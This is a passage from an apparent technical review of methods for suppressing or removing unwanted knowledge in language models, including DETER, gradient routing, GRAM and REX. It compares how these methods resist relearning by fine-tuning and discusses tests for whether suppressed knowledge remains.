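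The two kinds of step update the same weights but use separate optimiser states. An optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, and its state includes a running average of past gradients, which smooths out noise. If the average keeps 95 per cent of its value at each step, about half of an ascent gradient's contribution remains 13 steps later. If the two kinds of step shared an average, gradients from the push against medicine would affect the ordinary steps, and vice versa. Keeping separate averages prevents this but takes roughly a third to a half more memory.

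In a trial with the smallest model, sharing the state raised the loss on medical text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate states, and the loss on biology by 25.60, compared with 0.57. Nearly all the extra medical loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning on medicine, and the total fine-tuning needed to undo the suppression was about the same with shared and separate states. A model's loss on the suppressed subject before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how long the suppression will last.

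### How much training undoes it

Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes from scratch, then fine-tuned each on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. They counted the tokens each model needed to match the PubMed loss of a model trained on unfiltered text, using the learning rate that needed the fewest. The table shows each count divided by the count for a model with filtering alone. "Token filtering" hides individual medical words from the model instead of removing whole pages. The RMU model started as the filtered model and was trained on as much medical text as the DETER model.

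| Model size (weights) | Token filtering | RMU | DETER | Tokens needed after DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, while RMU stayed close to filtering alone. However, DETER's 2.09 million tokens in the largest model are only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text, or about 51 updates at the researchers' batch size. The model with filtering alone needed between two and three updates, so one more or less would noticeably change the ratio of 20.36. The growth from 0.39 to 2.09 million tokens is therefore firmer evidence that suppression lasts longer in larger models.

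Even when the 521-million-weight DETER model matched the PubMed loss, it did worse on medical exam questions than the filtered model did at the same point. In a longer attack on the two largest models, DETER kept scores on these questions lower than filtering alone did, but by the end it was no better as a defense than token filtering. DETER seems to delay early relearning more than it limits what an attacker can eventually teach the model. Glarou and Jaggi did not try combining DETER with token filtering.

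Training on PubMed articles also teaches the model medicine it never knew, so the count partly measures new learning. Feng, Xu and colleagues describe this as a general problem with unlearning tests in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. It matters especially here because filtering had already kept most medical text out of training. DETER may work largely by making medicine harder to learn, and only partly by suppressing what the model had already learned.

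All the models were small by current standards, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each version only once. Dangerous knowledge may also behave differently from medicine, which is a broad subject with plenty of text for both the filter and the forget set. They attacked the models only by fine-tuning on PubMed, and an attacker with better-chosen text might need less of it. They left for future work a comparison with methods that confine unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the network.

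### What it costs in biology

The next table shows how much the largest model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions rose, compared with a model trained on unfiltered text.

| Method | General questions | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

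DETER harmed performance on biology much less than RMU or token filtering did. Even so, its loss on biology rose by 0.59, which cuts the typical probability of each correct token by about 45 per cent. Filtering alone cuts it by about 36 per cent, which is most of the drop.

Adding DETER to filtering did less harm in larger models. At the same suppression strength, it raised the biology loss by 0.52 in the smallest model, 0.43 in the next and 0.30 in the third. In the largest, it raised the loss by only 0.15, but Glarou and Jaggi had also reduced the suppression strength for that model.

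Raising the learning rate of the ascent steps had diminishing returns in the three smaller models. At first, it made medicine much harder to relearn with little loss of general performance. Beyond a certain rate, general performance kept getting worse while medicine became hardly any harder to relearn.

### Why timing might matter

The clearest evidence that the timing of gradient ascent matters comes from applying it after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi did this to the 521-million-weight model, using the same documents as in DETER, and penalized changes to the model's predictions on other text. Relearning then took 1.06 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone, compared with 13.53 times when the ascent steps were spread through pretraining.

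The researchers also tried starting suppression 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, with an ascent step every 20 steps, which kept the total number of ascent steps the same.

| Model size (weights) | Relearning cost, from the start | Relearning cost, from 60% | Biology loss, from the start | Biology loss, from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.67 | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.78 | +0.73 | +0.96 |
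| 521 million | 13.53 | 16.01 | +0.70 | +1.02 |

Starting late made medicine harder to relearn at every model size, but did more harm to biology knowledge. The shorter interval between ascent steps does not explain the gain, because the smallest model's resistance to relearning was only 2.77 when it took an ascent step every 20 steps from the beginning. For the 521-million-weight model, starting from the beginning gave about 85 per cent of the late start's resistance and preserved more of the biology knowledge, so it is the better choice if biology matters.

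Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network early in training has not yet formed separate internal signals for medicine and other subjects. Suppressing medical knowledge at that stage may disrupt features used for every subject. Larger models may separate the subjects sooner, which would explain why starting early reduces their resistance less than it does in smaller models.

This doesn't explain why suppression in a finished model fades so fast, since a finished model should have the clearest separation. Alternating suppression with ordinary training may explain why suppression lasts longer when it is done during pretraining. After each push, the model takes 20 or 50 ordinary steps that rebuild its general abilities from the altered weights, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. A short edit at the end may leave most of the structure that supports medical knowledge in place,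 so a little fine-tuning reconnects it. The ordinary learning rate is also higher during most of pretraining than at its end, which lets the weights move further.

Developers could test this explanation by continuing a finished model's ordinary training on filtered text and adding an ascent step every 50 steps. If medicine were then as hard to relearn as it is after DETER, they could treat existing models the same way, without pretraining them again.

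## Can knowledge be stored where it can be switched off?

Suppressing knowledge is hard partly because the weights that store it also serve other purposes. Developers who pretrain their own model can avoid some of this difficulty by reserving a small part of the network for sensitive material, steering the learning of that material into the reserved part, and later removing that part or switching it off.

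### Choosing which weights learn from which text

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic technique. Normally every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing restricts this by multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask, a number that depends on the example's label. A mask of 1 lets an update through, and a mask of 0 blocks it.

Suppose a virology article produces a gradient of 0.5 for a weight in the general part of the network and 0.3 for a weight in the reserved part. With masks of 0 and 1, respectively, and a step size of 0.1, the general weight doesn't change and the reserved weight falls by 0.03. The network still uses both weights to predict the article's next word, because the masks affect only learning.

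Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge by adding neurons to some layers, training the network from scratch while routing selected text to the new neurons, and then deleting those neurons. Deletion also does some general damage, which they repair with a little training on the retain set.

This was tested on a small model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the forget set. When only some of these stories were labelled, the model forgot more than one trained with data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training, but it also became worse at other stories. When all of them were labelled, data filtering was the hardest method to undo with further training.

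One experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routed only 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage was not selective. But after 32 steps of repair and a short attempt to reteach the model from two biology documents, the loss on hazardous biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text.

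### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) presents an improved version, selective gradient masking, which reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups, each with its own rule.

| Training text | While the model predicts | While the model learns |
|---|---|---|
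| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network takes part | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as harmless | The reserved weights are zero | Only the general weights change |
| Unlabelled | The whole network takes part | All weights can change |

After training, developers set the reserved weights to zero permanently. The rule for harmless text prepares the model for this by making it run without those weights during training.

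The original technique blocked gradients at the activations. Training calculates gradients by working backwards through the network, so a block at one layer also changes the updates in earlier layers. This method also lets some general weights learn from the unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the gradients for that text normally, then discard those for the general weights just before the update.

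The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained one model on text without the biology articles and another on text that also lacked medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general performance, the masked model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model. Masking made learning general knowledge about 6 per cent less efficient.

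The researchers then trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

Undoing the masking took about two-thirds as much biology text as the roughly 137 million tokens in the original training set, while undoing RMU took less than a tenth. Some of the masked model's resistance may have come from its slightly worse general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general loss, it relearned like the model with the weak filter. The experiment is good evidence that masking resists relearning about as well as filtering, but not that it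 does better.

### Why unlabelled text can still reach the right weights

If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. Routing can limit the effect of such mistakes through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled text first builds features in the reserved part of the network that are useful for the subject as a whole. Those features then help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less prediction error to train the rest of the network on it.

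The way training updates weights makes this plausible. Ordinary training pushes a correct word's logit up less as the word becomes more likely, so if the reserved neurons raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the push shrinks to a ninth of its size. The remaining push changes each neuron's output weights in proportion to its activity, so neurons that already respond to the subject learn the most.

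In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's internal signal. Related unrouted words, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same number. Absorption did not occur in DEMix, an older design in which separate modules handle different kinds of text and only one is active at a time. This fits the explanation, because a module that is inactive on unlabelled text cannot reduce the error on it.

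Shilov and colleagues studied absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget set. When they turned off the masks, Spanish text mainly affected the reserved weights. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size cannot fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in them.

The researchers also measured how much knowledge leaked into the general weights. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Spanish is an easy test, though, because it differs from English far more than hazardous virology differs from ordinary medicine.

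### A separate switch for each subject

Selective gradient masking creates one removable part. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, presented a method with several, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each feed-forward layer has a large core and a small auxiliary module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

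h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + …

Here h_in is the signal entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each indicator m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. With four modules, one training run provides 16 combinations.

For a batch of text on a sensitive subject, the core and the matching module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch. The core, along with the attention layers and other shared weights, learns from it only with a probability the developers choose, typically 0.3 to 0.5.

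For a batch of general text, the program always uses and updates the core. With another chosen probability, typically 0.2 to 0.5, it also switches on and updates one module picked at random. This trains the core to work both with and without the modules.

To measure the results, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline trained normally on all the data:

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach the model's loss / baseline steps in full training

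Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and reaches a virology loss of 2.5 at step 6,000. A model that finishes with the same loss has a compute ratio of 0.6. The researchers find the matching step by fitting a smooth curve to the baseline's losses. Because the same fall in loss takes much more training late on than at the start, the ratio puts different subjects and model sizes on one scale in a way that raw losses do not. Much of a model's early progress on any subject comes from learning ordinary language, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the virology facts remain.

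### How closely GRAM matches filtering

Roland and colleagues first trained models with 26 million weights on 2 million children's stories about 48 topics, and gave four of the topics their own modules. They compared GRAM with separate filtered models and with LoRA, which trains small sets of added weights, called adapters, on the sensitive topics after the core has finished training. They also tested MaxEnt, which is applied after training and makes a model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The table shows compute ratios, which should be high in the first two columns and low in the last two.

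| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering on all four measures. Switching a module on or off also changed what the model wrote. Given a story opening about a strange whirring noise, the model introduced a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on and tiny farm robots when it was off.

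Both probabilities in the training rules involve trade-offs. When the core never learned from sensitive batches, the ratio was 0.88 for retained topics and 0.69 for removed ones. When it always learned from them, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, so the model contained more knowledge of the topics but its developers could remove less of it. Switching on a random module for every general batch made the core dependent on the modules, and its ratio fell to 0.79 without them.

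A larger test used models with 800 million weights and a training set of 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. One GRAM model approximated five filtered models with a fifth of their combined training compute. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly reversed MaxEnt, while GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did.

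A module can be partly switched on. Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a gate value t between 0 and 1. As t increased, the compute ratio for that module's subject rose smoothly from its level with the module removed to about 1, while performance on general text stayed the same. A developer could therefore offer partial access to a subject. However, lowering t weakens the module's whole contribution rather than targeting the most dangerous facts.

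### Missing labels and larger models

In practice, developers will not have a correct label for every document. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data for models with 400 million weights. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and updated all the weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat this text as general.

With all the sensitive modules removed, GRAM's compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower (0.96 compared with 0.99). This is what we would expect from absorption, but the researchers did not test the mechanism directly. They had to make the modules much smaller to get good results. They also removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would be more likely to miss unusual or disguised documents, which may resemble the labelled ones too little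 for a module to absorb them.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training data in proportion. GRAM, LoRA and filtering all kept general performance close to the baseline, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. They suggest that small models improve on a subject mainly by learning general language, which they can also learn from other text, while larger models improve more by learning knowledge specific to the subject, so removing text on that subject affects them more.

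This trend is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. The removed subjects also became harder to recover through fine-tuning as models grew, but the attack became relatively weaker. It always used half a million tokens, which was about 22 per cent of the training text on each subject for the smallest model and 0.2 per cent for the largest. The two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM's unusually good result on retained virology at 5 billion weights coincided with a change in how the program combined gradients, and the researchers exclude it from the trend.

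### A switch for each document

Giving each subject its own module is practical for four subjects, but removing one article or book needs much finer control. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) designed a method for passages that a model memorises because they repeat in its training data. They first tried strict gradient masking, which let repeated passages change only reserved neurons. The general neurons learned less because they were not trained on some useful text. They also came to depend on the reserved neurons, so removing the reserved neurons harmed the model.

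Memorisation sinks avoid the strict division. General neurons learn from all the text, but each repeated passage also activates its own small set of neurons, the sink, which is inactive for most other text. Between appearances of the passage, other text overwrites what the general neurons have memorised of it. Other text overwrites the sink less, so the memory builds up there. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated passages and new ones, and the models were still no worse at new text than an ordinary model.

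Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended this to about 6 million Wikipedia articles in a model with 1 billion weights. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. A random-number generator used each article's title to pick 100 neurons from the pool, so the same title always produced the same set.

The researchers switched an article off by activating the sink of the most similar other article instead. The model then lost most facts found only in the switched-off article but kept those shared with other articles, much like a retrained model. Gradient ascent and NPO weakened both kinds of fact at similar rates. Another model, with its sink for the Harry Potter books switched off, relearned the books as slowly as a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning reversed NPO within 10 steps.

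Switching off a sink leaves all the weights in place, so anyone who has the model and the rule for choosing neurons could switch an article back on. A developer could instead set the article's 100 neurons to zero, but other articles use some of the same neurons. If the sets are chosen at random, about 72 per cent of the other articles would lose at least one neuron in each layer, though usually only one or two. The method also depends on how developers divide up the data before training. If they give each publisher one sink, they cannot later use it to remove a single author.

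### Moving knowledge within a finished model

All these methods require training from scratch. But in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues proposed REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. In such a model, each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds experts for hazardous knowledge and later removes them.

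The program first counts how often each expert handles hazardous and general text. Suppose one expert handles 9 per cent of hazardous tokens and 8 per cent of general ones, while another handles 6 and 1 per cent. The second is more specialised in hazardous text, although it handles fewer tokens. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences between the two percentages and weakens the originals.

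During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies and the router, while general text updates only the original experts and the router and cannot pass through the copies. Additional losses train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and keep general tokens away from them. Since the original experts no longer learn from hazardous text, they gradually lose that knowledge through catastrophic forgetting. After training, the developers remove the copies and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

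Jin and colleagues tested three models on the hazardous biology questions from WMDP, where guessing scores 25 per cent. They also gave each model ordinary fine-tuning on another 250 million tokens, with the life-science material removed.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Added experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
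| Added experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the added experts, then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The added experts clearly hold hazardous knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. In Intern-S2, removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts had almost no effect. But removing the added experts alone left scores of 63 to 70 per cent, so much of the knowledge was also in the rest of the model. RMU suppressed most of what remained, but ordinary fine-tuning restored much of it.

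Fine-tuning with the added experts in place worked better, probably because they absorbed many of the updates related to hazardous subjects. Only the developer can do this, because the public version lacks those experts. The scores from fine-tuning without them are therefore a better guide to what someone who downloads the public version could recover. Even those scores were lower than after RMU alone. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge might recover more.

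### Limits and a simpler alternative

LoRA adapters do nearly as well as GRAM when the labels are accurate, because the core trains only on filtered text and stays frozen while each adapter learns a sensitive subject. Removing an adapter therefore leaves the core exactly as it was before the adapter learned that subject. When Roland and colleagues gave GRAM's modules the same structure as LoRA adapters, the results barely changed, so any difference between the methods comes from how they train.

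GRAM did better than LoRA when labels were missing. It also did better when several subjects were switched on together, a setting in which LoRA's performance declined. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that each advantage rests on a single experiment. LoRA may have benefited from the small amount of sensitive text, because an adapter can run out of capacity when it has much more to learn. LoRA is a reasonable first choice for a developer with reliable labels and only a few subjects to separate.

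Nobody has shown that GRAM works in a frontier model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company has not used it in any production model and may never do so. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing only to adapters on a frozen, already trained model with 32 billion weights, so it does not show whether routing would work during pretraining at that size.

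The main tests of GRAM and selective gradient masking measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful results on hazardous-knowledge exams. Prediction usually improves along with task performance, but a small average rise in loss may not reveal whether the model still has one crucial skill.

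Most released models are also trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would strengthen or erode the separation between core and modules. The REX results suggest that it matters whether the removable parts are present during that training. A user can also still supply the removed knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is.

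The hardest problem is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Someone designing a vaccine and someone designing a weapon may both need to know how a virus enters a cell. If that knowledge is in the module, switching the module off makes the model worse at legitimate biology, and if it is in the core, the model keeps it when the module is off. After REX, Qwen's score on a general exam fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent, and across the three models most of the decline was in biology and health subjects. GRAM's experiments put all the virology papers in one module, so they did not test whether training can separate the dangerous part of virology from the rest.

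## How can one tell whether suppressed knowledge is still there?

A model that has lost a piece of knowledge and a model that stores it but fails to use it may give the same wrong answer. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that this ambiguity remains even if a model's outputs perfectly match those of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. An image classifier's final layer, for example, turns internal signals into a score for each category, and it may ignore some combinations of signals. If the scores depend only on the first of two signals, the signals (2, 0) and (2, 5) lead to the same answer, even if the 5 appears only for pictures the model was meant to forget.

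Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied seven unlearning methods to only the final layer of a network that recognised ten kinds of object. Accuracy on the forgotten category fell from 94 per cent to almost zero, while accuracy on the others stayed at 93 or 94 per cent. Every earlier layer still processed the forgotten pictures exactly as before.

A refusal is even weaker evidence that knowledge is gone, because a model usually has to recognise a subject in order to refuse to discuss it. Low scores can mislead too. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that was asked which language an invented author writes in. Unlearning lowered the probability score from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's reply still contained the key word, "English".

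### Three levels of forgetting

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey, proposes a scale with three levels. In behavioural suppression, a model no longer produces the unwanted material in response to ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, its internal signals also carry less of the material, though someone might still recover part of it. In true forgetting, which corresponds to deletion, both its outputs and its internal signals match those of a retrained model. The survey concludes that most gradient-based methods achieve only behavioural suppression, and that none of the families of methods it covers achieves true forgetting.

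Questioning the model is enough to test for behavioural suppression, but testing for attenuation requires access to the model's activations or weights, and testing for true forgetting requires comparing the model with retrained models.

### Asking in another way

The easiest test is to ask for the same fact in a different way. A developer can reword the question, translate it or approach the fact indirectly, for instance by asking for the currency of the country where someone was born instead of the country itself. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, in most of the models tested, multi-step questions recovered more forgotten knowledge than direct ones. This was true of five methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), forgetting in one language does not necessarily carry over to others.

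A new question, like the independent probes used in memory research, may elicit knowledge that the usual question does not. If the model answers such questions correctly more often than chance, it probably still has the knowledge. Failure does not show that the knowledge is gone, because the tester may not have found a question that works.

Recovering answers with a prompt is less convincing evidence of suppressed knowledge when the prompt itself could have supplied them. Feng and colleagues examined a test in which a program searches for a string of text that raises a model's score when placed before each question. As a control, they trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions and used that copy to find a string. They then gave the string to the ordinary model, which had not been trained on the questions or put through unlearning. Its score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.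 A similar rise in an unlearned model would therefore not prove that the model had kept the knowledge.

### Reading the internal signals

A probe predicts the label from the activations at one layer, bypassing the model's own answer. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain enough information to identify the forgotten category, but the network may not have learned that information from the forget set.

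Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a network from scratch on nine of the ten categories. The network never chose the missing category, but a probe trained on labelled pictures of all ten identified it 77 per cent of the time, because features that distinguish nine kinds of object also help to distinguish a tenth. In a network that had undergone random relabelling, which trains on wrong labels for the forget set, the probe reached 92 per cent. Only the 15-point gap between the two networks is evidence of retained knowledge, so the 92 per cent alone would greatly exaggerate how much remained.

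A probe score as low as a retrained model's does not prove that the knowledge was deleted either. It may remain in a form that a simple classifier cannot read, or in weights that have little effect on the recorded activations.

### Relearning

A relearning test measures how much further training a model needs before the knowledge returns. A network that kept most of the necessary structure should need less than one that never had it. The training can also teach the knowledge anew, so the result means little unless a model retrained without that knowledge goes through the same process. The relearning tests of DETER and GRAM therefore included models trained on filtered data.

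Yong and colleagues retrained ten image classifiers without one of their ten categories. They then trained these and several unlearned networks on five pictures from the missing category and counted the training passes each network needed to recognise 90 per cent of new pictures from it.

| Network | Accuracy on the forgotten category | Probe accuracy | Passes needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
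| Retrained | 0% | 45% | 44–48 |
| Dampening | 0% | 70% | 25–35 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46% | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 75% | Did not relearn |

Dampening left traces on both tests. For each of the other two methods, the two tests gave conflicting results. SCRUB trains a network to differ from the original on the forget set and match it elsewhere. Its probe score was almost the same as after retraining, but it relearned the forget set about ten times faster. By the time it had relearned, it got every picture from the other categories wrong, so it may simply have started giving the same answer to everything. Amnesiac had the highest probe score but never relearned in the time allowed. Three of the ten retrained networks also failed to do so, so the range of 44 to 48 passes covers only the other seven.

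To tell whether retraining recovers suppressed knowledge or teaches it anew, a tester can train the model on some of the forgotten facts and question it about others. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that this recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy for every unlearning method tested on knowledge from pretraining.

The design assumes that learning one fact does not help with another. Feng and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU, using a model released before they were invented. Training the model on questions about some of the authors improved its answers about the rest. It could not have been remembering facts about the rest, so the questions must have shared patterns that made them easier to guess. Testers therefore need a control model that never learned the facts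 to measure how much of the improvement comes from such patterns.

### Trying the tests on known cases

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked several tests for suppressed knowledge on models built so that the correct answer was known in advance. The models were taught the birth cities of invented people. Some never saw the cities of 48 of these people. Others learned all the cities and were then trained against those 48 with their lower layers frozen. Those layers still processed each name exactly as before, so the knowledge was certainly still there.

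The table shows how well each test separated the suppressed models from one that was never taught the knowledge. A score of 0.5 means the test did not separate them at all, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

| Test | Separation |
|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0.52–0.55 |
| Rephrased questions | 0.51–0.58 |
| Probe at the last layer | 0.81–0.89 |
| Provisional answers read from the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 |
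| Relearning, tested on other facts | 0.65–0.80 |

Neither kind of question could distinguish suppression from ignorance. The other tests could, but they gave conflicting results when Kaleem applied them to models that had unlearned with NPO or RMU. Probes barely separated these models from the never-taught one (0.50 to 0.62). Relearning separated them slightly to moderately after NPO (0.58 to 0.69) and clearly after RMU (0.82). Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to their earlier values, which makes relearning fast, even when a simple probe can no longer detect a trace of the knowledge in the activations.

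*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes NPO and RMU as erasure because no prompt, password or trigger brings the knowledge back, and its own readout of internal signals does not detect it either. But it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge, so methods classed as erasure do not necessarily delete it.

Every unlearned model in Kaleem's experiments also gave the forgotten answers a lower probability than the never-taught model did. After RMU, the typical probability of the right city was about 2,400 times lower, and NPO lowered it much further. Missing knowledge alone would not make the right city this unlikely. NPO also lowered the probability of cities for people the models had never learned about, so general damage explains part of its effect, but the probability of the forgotten cities fell further.

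This check needs only output probabilities and a matching model that never learned the facts. It can show that an unlearned model differs from a retrained one, but not that the answer can be recovered. The models were small, with at most 0.6 billion weights, and each fact was a single word.

### Restoring the missing signals

A restoration test changes a network's internal signals, without further training, and checks whether the missing answer returns. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a restoration test to compare 12 unlearning methods. They took an image network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They then made it forget birds. In a second experiment, they used the ImageNette dataset and made the network forget gas pumps.

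To find the signals for birds, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of three of the network's later layers. They discarded features that were always or never active and gave each of the others an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that come from bird pictures, and recall is the share of bird pictures that activate it. Suppose a feature responds to 90 of 100 bird pictures and to 60 other pictures. Its precision is 0.6 (90/150), its recall is 0.9, and its F1 score is 0.72.

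Jang and colleagues kept the 20 highest-scoring features. Setting these to zero in the original network lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and changed its accuracy on the other categories by less than one point. The features therefore mattered specifically for recognising birds.

They then matched each feature j with its counterpart in the unlearned network, ran the same picture through both networks and replaced the unlearned network's value:

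new value = h_unl[j] + α × (h_orig[j] − h_unl[j])

Here h_orig[j] is the feature's activity in the original network, h_unl[j] its activity in the unlearned one, and α sets the strength of the change. The unlearned network's remaining layers then processed the altered signals. If the network now recognised birds, Jang and colleagues concluded that the method had only suppressed the knowledge.

The table shows accuracy on the forgotten category before restoration and the highest accuracy after it at any of the three layers.

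| Method | Birds before | Birds after | Gas pumps before | Gas pumps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Retraining from the pretrained checkpoint | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| Resetting layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the 12 methods rose above 80 per cent in both experiments. Jang and colleagues regard resetting layers as effective deletion and note that dampening resisted restoration better than most methods.

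### Retained knowledge or inherited features?

The retraining result complicates this conclusion. Retraining on the retain set is supposed to be the standard for deletion, yet accuracy on birds rose above 95 per cent at all three layers. But the retrained network started from a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes many kinds of bird. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet, so the checkpoint had probably seen some of the same gas pumps as well. The test may have detected real knowledge, but that knowledge need not have come from the forget set.

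Jang and colleagues also attribute the result to features inherited from pretraining. They still count it as suppression because they define deletion as removing all trace of a category from every layer. The usual definition lets a model keep whatever it would have learned without the forget set. Gao and colleagues' result with nine categories shows that a network can develop useful features for a missing category even without pretraining.

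If the retrained network is the standard, random relabelling matches it much better on this test than resetting layers does. The low scores for resetting and dampening may mean that these methods removed more than deletion requires, or that the later layers could no longer use the restored signals. For example, a network with intact bird features in its early layers would still score zero if a reset had destroyed the later layers' ability to turn those features into an answer.

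The strength of the inserted signals is another problem. With α at 1, the formula would copy the original network's value, but Jang and colleagues set α to 10. If a feature has an activity of 3 in the original network and 1 in the unlearned one, the test raises it to 21, seven times its original level. The signals also come from the original network, which has just classified the same picture as a bird. The test therefore shows that the later layers can respond to strong bird signals from outside, but not that the unlearned network can produce such signals itself.

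Inherited features cannot fully explain the retrained network's answers either. To answer "bird", the network must link those features to that label, but it was never trained on a CIFAR-10 bird labelled as one. Perhaps the amplified signals were so unlike those of the other nine categories that the unused label scored highest only because the other nine scored low.

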